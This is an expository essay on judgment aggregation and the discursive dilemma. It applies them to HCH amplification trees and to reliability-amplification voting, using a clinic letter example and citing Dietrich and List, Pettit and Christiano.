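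A group might accept this sensitivity because specialists can be more accurate. But fewer people then judge each premise, so their individual mistakes are less likely to cancel out. List calculates how much more accurate the specialists must be to make up for this. If 50 people each judge premises correctly 60% of the time, splitting them between two premises improves the group's accuracy once specialisation raises each person's accuracy above about 64%. With 52 people, four premises and a starting accuracy of 75%, the threshold is about 91%.

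At the clinic, a single specialist would replace a majority vote of three evaluators. If the evaluators are independent and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time, so the specialist has to be right more often than that. If each is right 75% of the time, the specialist has to exceed 84.4%.

These thresholds assume that people make mistakes independently, so they are probably too high for copies of one person. If Hugh misreads a table of recurrence rates, his copies will probably misread it the same way, and a vote among them would correct very little. So replacing a panel of Hughs with one Hugh loses less accuracy than replacing a panel of strangers with one of its members.

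### When every evaluator involved would refuse

In one row of the table, Evaluator 2 answers *p* and Evaluator 3 answers *q*. The letter goes out even though both would have held it back, because in the tree each judges only the premise he accepts.

*A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) shows that this problem is hard to avoid whenever different people settle different questions. Its example is a committee on climate change. Half the members are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed a threshold, and the other half are experts on whether emissions above that threshold would cause global warming. The first half think that emissions exceed the threshold but wouldn't cause warming. The second half think that emissions above the threshold would cause warming but that actual emissions are lower. If the committee trusts each half on its own subject,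 it must conclude that there will be global warming, which every member denies.

Their theorem says that no procedure can meet all of these requirements when the questions are *connected*:

- It accepts any profile of complete and consistent judgment sets.
- At least two people each have the power to settle at least one question.
- If everyone agrees on an answer, the group adopts it.
- The group's answers are consistent.

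Questions are connected if, for any two of them, we can pick an answer to each and find a (possibly empty) set of further judgments that is compatible with either answer but not with both together. For *p* and *q*, the further judgment is "don't send". It is compatible with the letter being accurate and with the letter respecting the patient's wishes, but not with both together.

The theorem also covers subgroups, even if a subgroup can settle its question only when its members are unanimous. So putting ten copies at each node and requiring them all to agree wouldn't remove the conflict.

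Dietrich and List also identify circumstances in which the conflict disappears. One is that some member *defers* to the others by adopting their answers on the questions they settle. His conclusion then matches the group's, so the members can't unanimously reject the group's conclusion. Another is that some member is *agnostic* and has no opinion on the questions that belong to others. Whatever they decide is then compatible with everything he believes.

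In an HCH tree, the copy at *p* has no opinion about the patient's wishes because nobody asked him about them. The top copy defers to the two copies below him, so nobody objects to sending the letter. Objections would appear only if the copies at *p* and *q* each read the whole file and gave an overall verdict.

Dietrich and List say that, for factual questions, whether to worry about objections that nobody has made depends on whether relying on the experts or respecting unanimous judgments is the better way to reach the truth. They don't settle which is better, since that depends on how competent the experts and the non-experts are. In the clinic, the copy at *p* may have spent a day checking the recurrence rate, while the copy at *q* would only glance at it. If the copy at *q* would refuse the letter because the rate looks old to him, his objection is weak evidence against sending it. The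 copy at *p* may have an equally hasty objection about the patient's wishes. Their unanimous refusal would then rest on two hasty judgments, and it might be right for the tree to send the letter.

This defence works less well for *q* than for *p*. If the copies disagree about how much an old request should count, spending more time with the messages doesn't necessarily make one of them an expert on the answer. Dietrich and List also discuss a different kind of right, a person's right over matters in his own private life, and they treat its weight as a question of values. At the clinic, that right belongs to the patient, and the copy at *q* decides the matter only because the question reached him in the tree.

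### If every copy judged the whole letter

On a strict reading of paulfchristiano's definition, a copy's answer depends only on the question he receives. Two copies who receive exactly the same text give exactly the same answer, so if a thousand copies read the whole file in the same form, they would all have the same judgment set. The majority's judgment set would be Hugh's own, and it would be consistent if his is. (Whether one person's answers are always consistent is a separate problem.)

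Agreement of this kind isn't evidence that the answers are good. In a comment on paulfchristiano's post, cousin_it imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes any Hugh who reads it into giving the same answer. If every Hugh in the tree were brainwashed this way, they would all agree.

Even sensible, identical copies can send a letter that each of them would hold back after reading the whole file. Suppose every Hugh who reads the whole file concludes that the letter is accurate, that the man's old request still stands, and that the letter should therefore wait. But the top copy in the tree has only skimmed the file, and his question for *q* doesn't mention the earlier message about statistics: "A patient asks when he can plan to return to work. Does the attached reply respect his wishes?" The copy at *q* sees a man asking about his future and a reply that answers him, so he says yes. The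 copy at *p* also says yes, and the letter goes out.

This error comes from an incomplete question, though it resembles the discursive dilemma because two premises pass and yet everyone would reject the conclusion. The copy at *q* wasn't told about the patient's old request, so it answered as if there were none. If the copies had all read the file and voted, they would have unanimously rejected both *q* and the letter. Adding more copies at *q* would only repeat the mistake, because they would all receive the same incomplete question. Passing down the earlier message would fix it.

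To get the dilemma's pattern, the copies have to disagree after they have all seen the same facts. That can happen if their answers depend on how they came to the facts. Suppose three copies of Hugh eventually read the whole file, but in different ways:

- One reads a balanced summary and accepts both premises.
- One has spent the day checking the recurrence rate and is satisfied with it. When he turns to the patient's messages, the old request strikes him as decisive, so he accepts *p* and rejects *q*.
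- One has spent the day on the messages and has decided that the man's new question overrides his old request. When he turns to the recurrence rate, it looks out of date, so he accepts *q* and rejects *p*.

Their judgment sets are the same as those of the clinic's three original evaluators. They would face the discursive dilemma if they voted on every question, but in HCH they don't vote. One copy checked the rate and answers *p*, and another studied the messages and answers *q*. The tree's output is therefore to send the letter, although two of the three copies would decide against sending it.

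In this case no fact is missing, so passing down more documents may not help. A note might help if it tells the copy who studied the messages that another Hugh has checked the rate. If he trusts the other Hugh's work, he accepts *p* as well and no longer objects. This is deference in the sense of Dietrich and List, and it seems more likely between copies of one person than between strangers. It's still not guaranteed, particularly for *q*, where a Hugh who gives great weight to the old request may not think a copy with more time has a better answer.

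The example is consistent with the strict definition of HCH. The text a copy receives includes the order of the documents and the wording of the question, so Hugh can give one fixed answer to each text and still give different answers to different presentations of the same facts.

### How often would the tree and the copies disagree?

A simple model gives some idea of how much this matters. Imagine a large pool of copies who have all seen the same file but approached it in different ways. As before, let *x* be the share who accept both premises, *y* the share who accept only *p*, *z* the share who accept only *q*, and *u* the share who reject both. If the tree fills each node with a random copy from this pool, the chance that it sends the letter is

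(*x* + *y*)(*x* + *z*) = *x* + *yz* − *xu*.

The share of copies who would send the letter after judging all of it is *x*. So the tree is more likely than a single copy to send the letter when *yz* is greater than *xu*. This happens when copies who find fault with one premise tend to accept the other. If the same copies tend to find fault with both, the tree is less likely to send it. If the answers to the two premises are independent, the tree and a single copy are equally likely to send it.

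With more premises, we multiply the shares that accept each one. The table includes two cases from the previous section, in which 100 evaluators judged ten premises:

| Pool of copies | Would send after judging everything | Chance that the tree sends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two premises; a third accept both, a third only *p*, a third only *q* | 33% | 44% |
| Two premises; 70% accept each, independently | 49% | 49% |
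| Ten premises; a different 6% reject each one | 40% | 54% |
| Ten premises; the same 40% reject all of them | 60% | 0.6% |

In every row, a majority of the pool accepts each premise, so an ordinary premise-based vote would always result in sending the letter. The tree's decision is much less predictable. In the third row, most copies would refuse to send the letter, but the tree sends it slightly more than half the time.

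In the last row, 60% of the copies would send the letter, but the tree almost never does. Ten random copies must all answer favourably, and the chance of that is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The discursive dilemma can't cause this kind of error, since a majority for sending is also a majority for each premise. If a tree doesn't send a letter that most copies would send, either the nodes lacked context or the questions went to unrepresentative copies.

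Real nodes wouldn't be random draws, because the copy at *p* always answers right after thinking about accuracy. If close study makes Hugh stricter, the copy at each node will reject premises that most copies would accept, and the tree will hold back too many letters. If close study settles his doubts, as in the example above, the tree will send letters that many copies would refuse. The model doesn't show which is more common.

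### Who is at the node?

How much the copies would disagree also depends on what "the human" in HCH is. Hubinger (2020) argues in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that whether HCH is aligned depends heavily on which people are in the tree and what policy they follow. He describes the hope that the designers can control what these people do, though someone might still follow a bad policy by accident or on purpose.

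We can picture the human as a worker hired through a crowdsourcing site such as Mechanical Turk. He receives a short question in ordinary language, thinks about it briefly, perhaps asks other workers some sub-questions, and replies. The case for trusting the tree rests on his good intentions and his human way of reasoning. He has no instructions on how to weigh an old request against a new question, so he uses his own judgment. Copies of one such worker would share his general outlook, but their answers could vary with the wording and with what they had just read. If the nodes are different workers, they may not even share an outlook, and their counterfactual profile could be as varied as any other crowd's.

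At the other extreme, a lookup table could replace the human. A research team would write down perhaps a hundred million possible questions in advance and specify, for each one, which sub-questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Every node uses the same table, so the copies always treat an identical question the same way and can't disagree about it. But if two phrasings of *q* have separate entries, the team could give them incompatible answers by mistake. A person at the node would have noticed that the two phrasings meant the same thing, but the table can match only what its writers included.

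A lookup table can also introduce the dilemma at an earlier stage, because even if the nodes are uniform, several researchers had to agree on the entries. Suppose the table contains direct answers about the clinic's letter, and the researchers voted on each entry separately. They could approve "the letter is accurate" and "the letter respects his wishes" but also approve "don't send the letter", although each researcher's own answers were consistent. The discursive dilemma would then be in the table before any node used it. The researchers could avoid this by leaving out the direct entry about sending the letter and deriving that answer from the other two.

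A person who follows an overseer's manual falls between these extremes. The research team trains him to break questions down according to the manual's rules and monitors his work. The manual serves much the same purpose as the table but is shorter. Nobody could write a German translation of every ten-word English sentence, but a trained translator can translate whichever one he receives. Unlike the table, he can also handle a spelling mistake or an odd phrase.

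A manual would reduce disagreement only where it contains a definite instruction. For example, if it included a rule that a patient's request not to see statistics stands until he withdraws it in plain words, the copies who disagreed about the old request would agree. The rule would help less if it were unclear whether a message withdrew the request.

For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the manual settles each premise four times out of five and that, when it doesn't, three workers judge the premise independently, each accepting it with probability two thirds. If all three judged the whole letter and voted on every question, the discursive dilemma would arise about 0.5% of the time, compared with 13.2% without the manual.

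The manual makes the workers more alike, but not necessarily more accurate. If the rule about old requests is wrong, every node that applies it will make the same mistake, and neither voting nor comparing copies would reveal it.

### One mind or a large team?

People who work on HCH have different ideas of what the whole tree represents. paulfchristiano's phrase "enlightened judgment" suggests one mind that has had much more time to think. On this view, a disagreement between the copies at *p* and *q* looks like one person's indecision, and it would be odd to count his conflicting thoughts as votes.

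Others think of HCH as a large team whose members are all copies of the same person. Someone looking for a house could send one copy to check how safe a neighbourhood is and another to check its prices, and a third could combine their reports. They hope that many copies who are not experts can together match an expert. This doesn't require the team to reason as one person would after thinking for a long time. Hubinger likewise describes HCH as "a massive tree of humans consulting each other to answer questions."

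The team view seems closer to how the tree works. A person who judges the letter alone can read the old request and then return to the recurrence rate with a new question, such as whether the reply needs it at all. In the tree, the copy at *p* gets this thought only if another copy realises that it matters and puts it into a message. The copies also don't share a memory. In the discussion under paulfchristiano's post, Vaniver pointed out that a tree working on mathematics might prove the same intermediate result thousands of times in different branches, whereas a single mathematician would remember having proved it.

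But a team can still have something like a single point of view. List contrasts a well-organised committee with the people who happen to be in London's Leicester Square at the same time. The committee can form collective judgments because it has a procedure for reaching and declaring them, which the crowd lacks. He also notes that a group may seem to act like an agent that responds to reasons if it derives its conclusions from its judgments on the premises. HCH fits this description because the top copy's answer serves as the whole tree's answer and follows from the answers below it.

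List compares the distributed procedure to large experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina described them. Many researchers and technicians, with expertise substantially divided among them, contribute to one result. In molecular biology, by contrast, Knorr Cetina found that individual researchers still hold the knowledge.

On both views, the top copy receives one answer to each question, so the dilemma doesn't appear in HCH's output. The views differ on how to interpret the counterfactual profile. If HCH is supposed to give Hugh's own considered judgment, a tree that sends a letter most informed Hughs would refuse seems to have failed. If HCH is a team, the majority of informed copies has no special authority, since a copy who has read everything briefly may judge the recurrence rate less well than a specialist who has read only part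 of the file. The tree should then be judged by whether it sends the right letters.

A variant called strong HCH narrows the gap between the two views. In basic HCH, a copy asks another copy a question, gets an answer and has no further contact with him. In strong HCH, a copy can ask the same copy follow-up questions, and messages can include pointers to other copies who know something relevant. When paulfchristiano guessed that a ten-level tree might get from no calculus to general relativity, he assumed that the copies could use pointers.

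At the clinic, this would let the copy at *q* ask the copy at *p* why the draft includes a recurrence rate, and learn that the man's plans depend on it. He could also forward the old request. The tree would then be much less likely to send a letter because nobody passed on a message. The copies might also defer to each other more often, because each could ask how carefully the other had checked his premise.

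The effect on disagreement is harder to predict, because longer exchanges give the copies more information in common but also give each copy more experience that the others lack. A Hugh who has spent a week corresponding about cancer statistics may weigh the patient's request differently from one who has spent that week reading the patient's letters.

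## Can a single judge run into the same conflict alone?

Suppose the clinic gives up the tree and asks one evaluator to read the whole file and answer all three questions. The conflict seems bound to disappear, since nobody can disagree with him. Kornhauser and Sager think that an idealised person "who had worked out all the kinks" could put both her reasons and her final choices in rational order, whereas a group in the paradox can do this for its reasons or its outcomes, but not both.

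Real evaluators have kinks. One person's answer sheet can say yes to accuracy, yes to the patient's wishes and no to sending the letter, exactly like the majority row of the three-person panel. It can happen in several ways, and only one of them is the discursive dilemma:

| How the evaluator answers | *p*, *q*, "send?" | Source of the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All questions together, accepting what follows | yes, yes, yes | There is none |
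| All questions together on three days, with a majority taken on each question | yes, yes, no | Pooling answers that were consistent each day |
| Each question once, in isolation | yes, yes, no | His own answers contradict one another |
| "Yes" whenever he is more than 50% sure | yes, yes, no | Rounding his degrees of confidence |

### All the questions in one sitting

In the simplest case, the evaluator decides that the letter is accurate and respects the patient's wishes, sees that the clinic's rule now requires sending it, and answers yes. If he had doubted *q*, he would have answered no to sending it. He is the only member of the panel, so the majority's answers are his own. List and Pettit's impossibility theorem applies only to groups of two or more, because with one person the rule "adopt his answers" meets all the theorem's conditions.

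A single judge avoids the conflict by accepting what follows from his own answers, but reading the whole file doesn't guarantee that he will. Kornhauser and Sager describe Liza, who puts down a murder mystery to work on an essay. She may be thinking of the deadline or her co-author, or she may simply enjoy writing. These considerations can conflict, and she has probably not thought about all of them. She may also know what she ought to do and fail to do it. An evaluator who reads everything and then decides whether to send the letter based on a general feeling about it can contradict himself just as easily.

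### The same judge on three days

Suppose the evaluator judges the whole letter on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, without looking at his earlier answers. On Monday he accepts both premises. On Tuesday, after speaking to another patient upset by statistics, he thinks the old request should stand, so he rejects *q*. On Wednesday he accepts *q* again, but a new study makes him doubt the recurrence rate, so he rejects *p*. Each day's answers are consistent, but if the clinic takes the majority on each question, it accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion.

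This is formally the discursive dilemma, with days in place of people. The conditions for two premises are the same, except that *x*, *y* and *z* are shares of occasions instead of shares of evaluators. If the evaluator independently accepts each premise with probability two thirds each day, three days of answers produce the dilemma 13.2% of the time, the same rate as for three independent evaluators. Calling one model several times and keeping the most common answer to each question has the same structure, provided that each call answers the whole set of questions consistently.

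In practice, a single judge's answers on different days probably resemble one another more than three strangers' answers do. Pooling his answers can produce the dilemma only if he wavers on both premises and rejects them on different days. If he changes his mind about the patient's wishes but always accepts the recurrence rate, he never accepts *q* alone, and the dilemma can't arise.

Sometimes his opinion of the letter hasn't changed. A commenter on *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a forum post about the dilemma, argues that the two judges who acquit in the contract case may not disagree about anything substantive. One finds that the defendant's conduct wasn't what the contract forbade, and the other finds that the contract didn't forbid what he did. Similarly, our evaluator might dislike the bare percentage in the letter on both Tuesday and Wednesday. On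 Tuesday he calls it disrespectful to a man who asked for no statistics, and on Wednesday he calls it misleading and therefore inaccurate. His objection is the same both days, but each premise gets only one "no", so a majority vote on each premise discards it. In this case the clinic would do better to trust his verdict on the whole letter.

Whether the judge has to reconcile his three sittings is part of a more general question that Easwaran and Stern discuss in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. Bayesians, who treat rational belief as a matter of probabilities, usually hold that a person's degrees of belief should fit together over time because he will suffer if they don't. The philosopher David Christensen replied that groups also suffer when their members' beliefs don't fit together, yet this doesn't oblige everyone to agree. Easwaran and Stern accept his point but think there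 is real pressure to make beliefs fit together when the parties share a dimension of value and can coordinate their actions, whether they are different people or one person at different times.

If the evaluator keeps notes, his three sittings meet this description, since they all concern one letter to one patient. He can reread the notes and decide which day's judgment was best. Separate calls to a model may serve the same purpose, but they can't coordinate unless the scheme shows each call the others' answers.

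### One question at a time

Suppose instead that the clinic sends the evaluator one question a day. On Monday he says the letter is accurate, on Tuesday that it respects the patient's wishes, and on Wednesday that the clinic shouldn't send it. These answers contradict one another, and because they come from one person rather than from majority votes, the conflict is ordinary incoherence.

He may have held contradictory views all along and not noticed, because he never saw the questions side by side. He may also have been consistent each day and changed his mind in between:

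| | *p* | *q* | Send? | Answer the clinic asked for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | yes | no | no | *p*: yes |
| Tuesday | no | yes | no | *q*: yes |
| Wednesday | no | yes | no | Send: no |

The clinic has combined one answer from each of three consistent judgment sets. Unlike the top copy in HCH, it asks about the conclusion separately instead of deriving it from the other two answers, so the conclusion may be inconsistent with them.

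The recorded answers are the same whether the judge contradicted himself or changed his mind, so the clinic has to ask again, perhaps with all three questions on one page. If his new answers are consistent, asking the questions separately had allowed the conflict. If he writes yes, yes, no again and stands by it, he may disagree with the clinic's rule, or he may mean something weaker by "yes" than the clinic assumed.

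Individual incoherence can also make a panel appear to face the discursive dilemma. If three evaluators each answer yes, yes, no, the majority's answers contradict each other even though the evaluators agree completely, and no way of counting their votes on all three questions would fix this. Distinguishing this case from a real discursive dilemma requires each evaluator's full set of judgments.

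### Confident about each premise, doubtful about the conclusion

An evaluator can also write yes to every premise and no to the conclusion on purpose. Suppose the clinic divides its check of the letter into five premises, all of which must hold. The evaluator is 80% sure of each, and he treats them as independent. The probability that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

If the judge answers yes whenever he is more than 50% sure, he accepts all five premises and rejects the conclusion. His probabilities are consistent, and the contradiction appears only when he turns them into yes-or-no answers.

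A single judge can face the conflict with just two independent premises. If he is 70% sure of each, he is only 49% sure that both are true. The arithmetic is the same as for a very large panel whose members each accept a premise with that probability, so the same limits apply. If he is equally confident in each of five independent premises, he faces the conflict when that confidence is between 50% and about 87%.

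If the premises aren't independent, 80% confidence in each is compatible with anything from 0% to 80% confidence that all five are true. If all five are true when the clinic opened the right patient's file and false when it didn't, he is also 80% sure of the conclusion. If he instead knows that exactly one of the five is wrong but has no idea which, he is 80% sure of each one and certain that they don't all hold.

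Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, use a similar case to compare one uncertain person with a panel. The person considers three possible worlds equally likely, and in each world a different one of three claims is false and the other two are true. He is therefore two thirds sure of each claim and certain that they aren't all true. If we replace the three worlds with three voters, we get the workers who owned their company and each rejected a different premise. The person's confidence in a claim corresponds to the share of voters who accept it.

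The comparison isn't exact. A panel can inspect its members' complete judgment sets, but a rule that turns degrees of belief into yes-or-no beliefs receives only the person's confidence in each claim, which corresponds to the bottom row of the voting table.

### The lottery and preface paradoxes

Raising the standard for a "yes" doesn't remove the conflict if there are enough premises. An example is the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961. In Dietrich and List's version, someone considers a lottery with a million tickets. He is 99.9999% sure that any particular ticket will lose, so he believes it will. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, but he knows that one will.

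David Makinson's preface paradox is closer to the clinic's problem. An author believes every statement in her book, since she would have removed any she didn't believe. In the preface she admits that the book surely contains mistakes, because long books do. Nothing guarantees a mistake the way the lottery's rules guarantee a winner. Her doubt about the book comes from many small doubts about its parts, as does the evaluator's doubt about the letter.

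For a fixed number of premises, a high enough standard does rule out contradictions. The clinic's five premises and the statement "they don't all hold" can't all be true, so their six probabilities add up to at most five and can't all be above five sixths (83.3%). An evaluator who says yes only when he is surer than that will never contradict himself on this letter. But if he is 80% sure of each premise, he can't answer any of the questions. If he is 90% sure of each, he accepts all five premises but is only 59% sure of the conclusion, so he leaves it open. List distinguishes consistency, which this evaluator has, from deductive closure, which requires him to accept whatever follows from his answers.

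Dietrich and List prove that the difficulty is general. Except in limiting cases, no rule for turning degrees of belief into yes-or-no beliefs can do all of the following:

- work for any coherent degrees of belief,
- produce consistent and complete beliefs,
- make each answer depend only on the person's confidence in that one claim,
- and leave the answers of someone who is already certain about everything unchanged.

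If the person may leave some questions open but must still satisfy deductive closure, he can believe only what he is certain of. The proof uses a theorem about groups, the judgment-aggregation version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem for voting. Dietrich and List think the best ways to avoid this result are to let an answer depend on more than one degree of belief, or to require less than full deductive closure.

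Douven and Romeijn (2007), in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, argue in the opposite direction, from a theorem about the lottery to a result about voting. They treat each voter as one of several equally likely possible worlds. Their result covers rules whose verdict on one proposition can depend on the votes on others, in however complicated a way, as long as the propositions' meaning and order make no difference. If every two voters disagree about something and the agenda contains enough propositions, such a rule must require unanimity to avoid contradictions while accepting the conjunction of whatever it accepts. For a single judge with equally likely possibilities, requiring unanimity corresponds to requiring certainty.

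A judge can escape this result by taking the questions in order. Douven and Romeijn discuss a proposal by the philosopher Gilbert Harman that, after accepting a claim, we should treat it as certain and update our other probabilities before considering the next one. If the evaluator with five independent premises considers them first, accepting one doesn't affect his confidence in the others, so he accepts all five and must then send the letter.

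If he starts with the conclusion, he rejects it, because he is only 33% sure of it. He then assumes that at least one premise fails and goes through them in order. He is 70% confident in the first, so he accepts it. His confidence is then 66% in the second and 59% in the third, so he accepts those too. It falls to 44% for the fourth, which he rejects, and returns to 80% for the fifth, which he accepts. His answers are consistent, but he rejected the fourth premise only because it was fourth on the list. Douven and Romeijn report that critics have objected to this dependence on order in the lottery, and point out that the same objection applies to groups that vote on questions in sequence. Douven also argues in *The Sequential Lottery Paradox* that Harman's principle creates a further paradox when high probability is enough for acceptance.

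The evaluator with five yeses and a no may not need to change anything. Kyburg gave up the principle that someone who accepts two claims must accept their conjunction. *Individual Coherence and Group Coherence*, by Briggs, Cariani and colleagues, proposes a standard of coherence other than logical consistency, and this standard avoids the usual doctrinal paradox. But Fitelson (2013), presenting this joint work, adds that more complex versions of the paradox can still arise under the new standard.

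The evaluator's answers are harmless as long as whoever reads them knows that "yes" means "more than 50% sure". An amplification tree could lose this information. If five nodes each correctly judge their own premise to be 80% likely and answer "yes", the top node derives "send", although the letter has only a one in three chance of meeting all the conditions.

Averaging several people's probabilities doesn't remove the problem either if someone rounds the averages. *The Discursive Dilemma and Probabilistic Judgement Aggregation* (Pivato, 2008) gives an example with three jurors whose average confidence is 67% in each of two premises and 33% in the conclusion. Rounding again gives yes, yes, no. Pivato concludes that such rounding is generally impossible to do properly and usually unnecessary. The clinic needs a yes-or-no decision about whether to send the letter, but not about each premise.

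### Rejecting the conclusion and revising a premise

An overseer who judges all the premises can change his earlier answers when he sees what they imply. Suppose he accepts both *p* and *q*, then pictures the man opening the letter and feels sure that the clinic shouldn't send it. He can reread the file to work out why, and may find that when he answered *q*, he was thinking about the man's new question and forgot the old request. In that case he changes his answer to *q* and holds the letter back.

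He may also find that both premises are true but the clinic's rule is incomplete. Perhaps the patient has an appointment tomorrow, and his doctor should discuss the recurrence rate with him in person. The rule then needs a premise about timing. Or he may decide that his reaction had nothing to do with this patient, and send the letter.

Separate nodes can't do this on their own, because the copy at *p* never learns what conclusion the two answers lead to. The top copy sees both answers but may not know the reasons for them. If he thinks the letter is wrong, he can overrule the copies below or ask another question, but he can't tell which of them overlooked something unless he studies their work.

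A group can also keep its vote against the conclusion and give up a premise, but it has to choose which one. The clinic's panel accepted *p* and *q* by the same two-to-one margin, so the vote counts give no reason to give up one rather than the other.

A single overseer's confidence in each premise may be a better guide to which one he should reject. Suppose he is 90% sure of *p* and 60% sure of *q*, and treats them as independent. A reliable colleague who knows the patient then tells him that at least one premise is false, without saying which. His confidence should fall to 78% in *p* and 13% in *q*, so he should keep *p* and reject *q*.

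This can still leave him with inconsistent answers. If he was 80% sure of each of five independent premises and learns that at least one is false, his confidence in each falls only to 70%. By his own standard he should keep accepting all five, even though he knows they aren't all true. He is in the same position as the author in the preface paradox.

The colleague's verdict justifies a revision because it is new information. If the overseer rejects the conclusion only because he has multiplied his own confidence levels together, he has learned nothing new about any premise, so his confidence in each should stay at 80%. If he then changes one answer to "no" to make his answers consistent, he misreports what he thinks. His feeling about the whole letter counts as evidence to the extent that it reflects something his separate answers missed, such as his experience of how patients react to similar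 letters.

### Consistency with earlier decisions

The overseer will judge many letters, and what he decides about this one may conflict with what he decided before. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group with a lasting purpose will run into this problem, even if it never votes on premises and a conclusion at the same meeting. His example is a political party that decides in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to increase other spending. Its members think as follows:

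| | Raise taxes? | Spend more on defence? | Spend more elsewhere? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member A | no | yes | no, cut it |
| Member B | no | no, cut it | yes |
| Member C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

Each member has a way to pay for what he wants, but if the party follows the majority on each issue, it promises to spend more on everything without raising taxes.

Pettit thinks the party will usually have to let its decisions in March and June settle the question in September. If its judgments contradict one another, the actions based on them can't all serve the same purpose, and its followers will stop taking it seriously. It may sometimes revoke an earlier decision, or even live with an inconsistency, but it can't do either often.

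Part of this argument also applies to a single overseer. Suppose he decided last month that a new question about the future overrides an old request not to see statistics. If he now rejects the letter because the old request still stands, he should ask whether last month's decision was wrong or whether the two patients' situations differ. This matters more if a model trains on his answers. Two conflicting decisions with no explanation give the model no stable standard to learn, and it may learn a distinction he never intended.

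He could respect his earlier decision in more than one way. Kornhauser and Sager contrast Pettit, who wants a group's reasons to determine its outcomes, with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin's ideal judge, Hercules, takes the outcomes of earlier cases as given and looks for the best principle that fits them, even if the judges in those cases gave different reasons. The overseer would follow Pettit by keeping last month's principle and sending the new letter. He would follow Dworkin by keeping last month's outcome and looking for a principle that also lets him hold this letter back. He might decide that an old request lapses only when the patient asks about recurrence directly, which last month's patient did and this one didn't.

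### Does this let him bend the premises?

An overseer who can revise his premises can also start from the verdict he wants and adjust the premises to fit. Suppose he dislikes giving statistics to any patient. He accepts *p* and *q*, sees that he would have to send the letter, and then decides that the recurrence rate looks out of date. His final judgment set is no, yes, no. It is consistent and matches that of Evaluator 3, who honestly doubted the figure. If he had left his answers as yes, yes, no, the clinic would at least have seen that something needed explaining.

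The clinic's rule makes this easier when he wants to hold a letter back, because he needs only one premise to fail, and if there are ten, he can choose whichever is easiest to doubt. If he wants to send a letter, he has to overturn every "no" he has given.

Separate nodes offer some protection, because a copy who checks the recurrence rate without knowing what depends on it has less reason to distort his answer. A group that votes openly on the premises lacks this protection. In the French Assembly of 1789, the reactionaries could have defeated the proposal in such a vote by pretending to doubt that two chambers would bring stability.

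Still, reasoning backwards from a conclusion isn't bending in itself, since Hercules does it in every case. It becomes bending when the conclusion has no independent support, or when the overseer rejects the wrong premise. If he was 90% sure of *p* and 60% sure of *q*, and learns only that they aren't both true, he has no good reason to reject *p* and keep *q*. The clinic can detect this if the overseer writes down his answers and his confidence in them before he considers the conclusion.

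His other decisions provide a second check. If he rejects this letter because its recurrence rate is five years old, he should also have rejected earlier letters with equally old figures, and he will have to reject later ones like them. An excuse he invents for one letter is hard to sustain when he has to apply it to fifty.

Neither check would catch everyone. An overseer who guesses early where his answers will lead can adjust the first ones he writes down. One who always dislikes giving statistics may be willing to reject all fifty letters, and then his decisions are consistent but all biased in the same way.

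## Where do working schemes pool the verdicts of several evaluators?

In idealised HCH, one copy answers each question, without a vote. People who build real schemes have to handle evaluators' mistakes and train a model on somebody's answers. Both tasks lead them to combine several evaluators' verdicts, sometimes by an explicit vote and sometimes implicitly during training.

### Voting to correct mistakes

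The more work is delegated, the more likely a mistake is to ruin the result. Suppose each assistant gives a disastrous answer 1% of the time, and a single such answer ruins the result. Someone who relies on ten assistants gets a ruined result almost 10% of the time. If each of the ten relies on ten others, the figure is about 63%, and with one more level failure is almost certain.

In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed a countermeasure called reliability amplification. It samples three agents instead of one. They talk for a while, each proposes an action, and each then votes for every proposal it approves of. The group adopts the proposal with the most approvals and breaks ties at random.

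Let ε be the chance that an agent goes wrong. There are three cases to consider:

- If no agent goes wrong, the group's answer is sound.
- If two or three go wrong, the group is lost. The chance of this is about 3ε², or 0.03% when ε is 1%.
- If exactly one goes wrong, which has a chance of about 3ε, everything depends on the vote. A group that chose among the three proposals at random would pick the bad one a third of the time, so its failure rate would be ε again and the extra agents would have achieved nothing.

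The gain therefore comes from the two sound agents recognising each other's proposals as sound. If they always manage it, the failure rate drops from ε to O(ε²), which means at most some constant times ε². Christiano regards this as roughly the best case. With ten assistants, voting would cut each one's failure rate from 1% to 0.03%, and delegation would raise the total only to 0.3%, so the two steps together would leave the system more reliable than a single agent. (If ε starts above about 3.5%, they leave it less reliable.)

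He expects the real gain to be smaller. If the sound agents spot the bad proposal half the time and otherwise choose at random, the failure rate only halves. The procedure can be repeated with groups of three in place of single agents, but offsetting a tenfold increase in the failure rate would take four rounds, and therefore 81 agents per question. Arguing also takes time that the agents could have spent on the question, and a bad agent who is much cleverer than the other two might propose something with a flaw they can't see.

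One reader objected that the argument assumes a small chance of failure on *every* question. If agents get a particular question wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of three gets it wrong 65% of the time. Christiano treats such questions as a separate problem.

Engineers have long made computers more reliable by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result, which works because a calculation has one correct result. But a patient's letter has many acceptable answers, and three sound agents will probably write three different ones. Christiano gives the example of an agent that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the agents with good answers can't agree on anything, voting can't single out the bad answer, and the failure rate stays at 1%. Approval voting helps because an agent can approve an answer it didn't write.

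However, this argument divides agents into sound and unsound, and the clinic's evaluators don't divide that way. Evaluators 2 and 3 both reject the letter, but each accepts the premise that the other rejects. If both are sound, their votes only determine which of two reasonable views prevails on each question, rather than correcting a mistake. The discursive dilemma can arise in such cases.

### Votes at each node and votes on whole answers

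In Christiano's implementation, the vote comes directly before the step that builds the HCH tree, so each assistant in the tree is a small group that votes. At the clinic, three copies would vote on *p*, three more on *q*, and another three on whether to send the letter.

If the last three apply the clinic's rule to the two answers they receive, the result is consistent, and the tree is a distributed premise-based procedure with subgroups of three. But they might read the letter and vote on their own impression of it, or another branch of the tree might ask directly whether the letter may go out. In either case, the tree takes a separate majority vote on each question, and the three majorities can be yes, yes and no.

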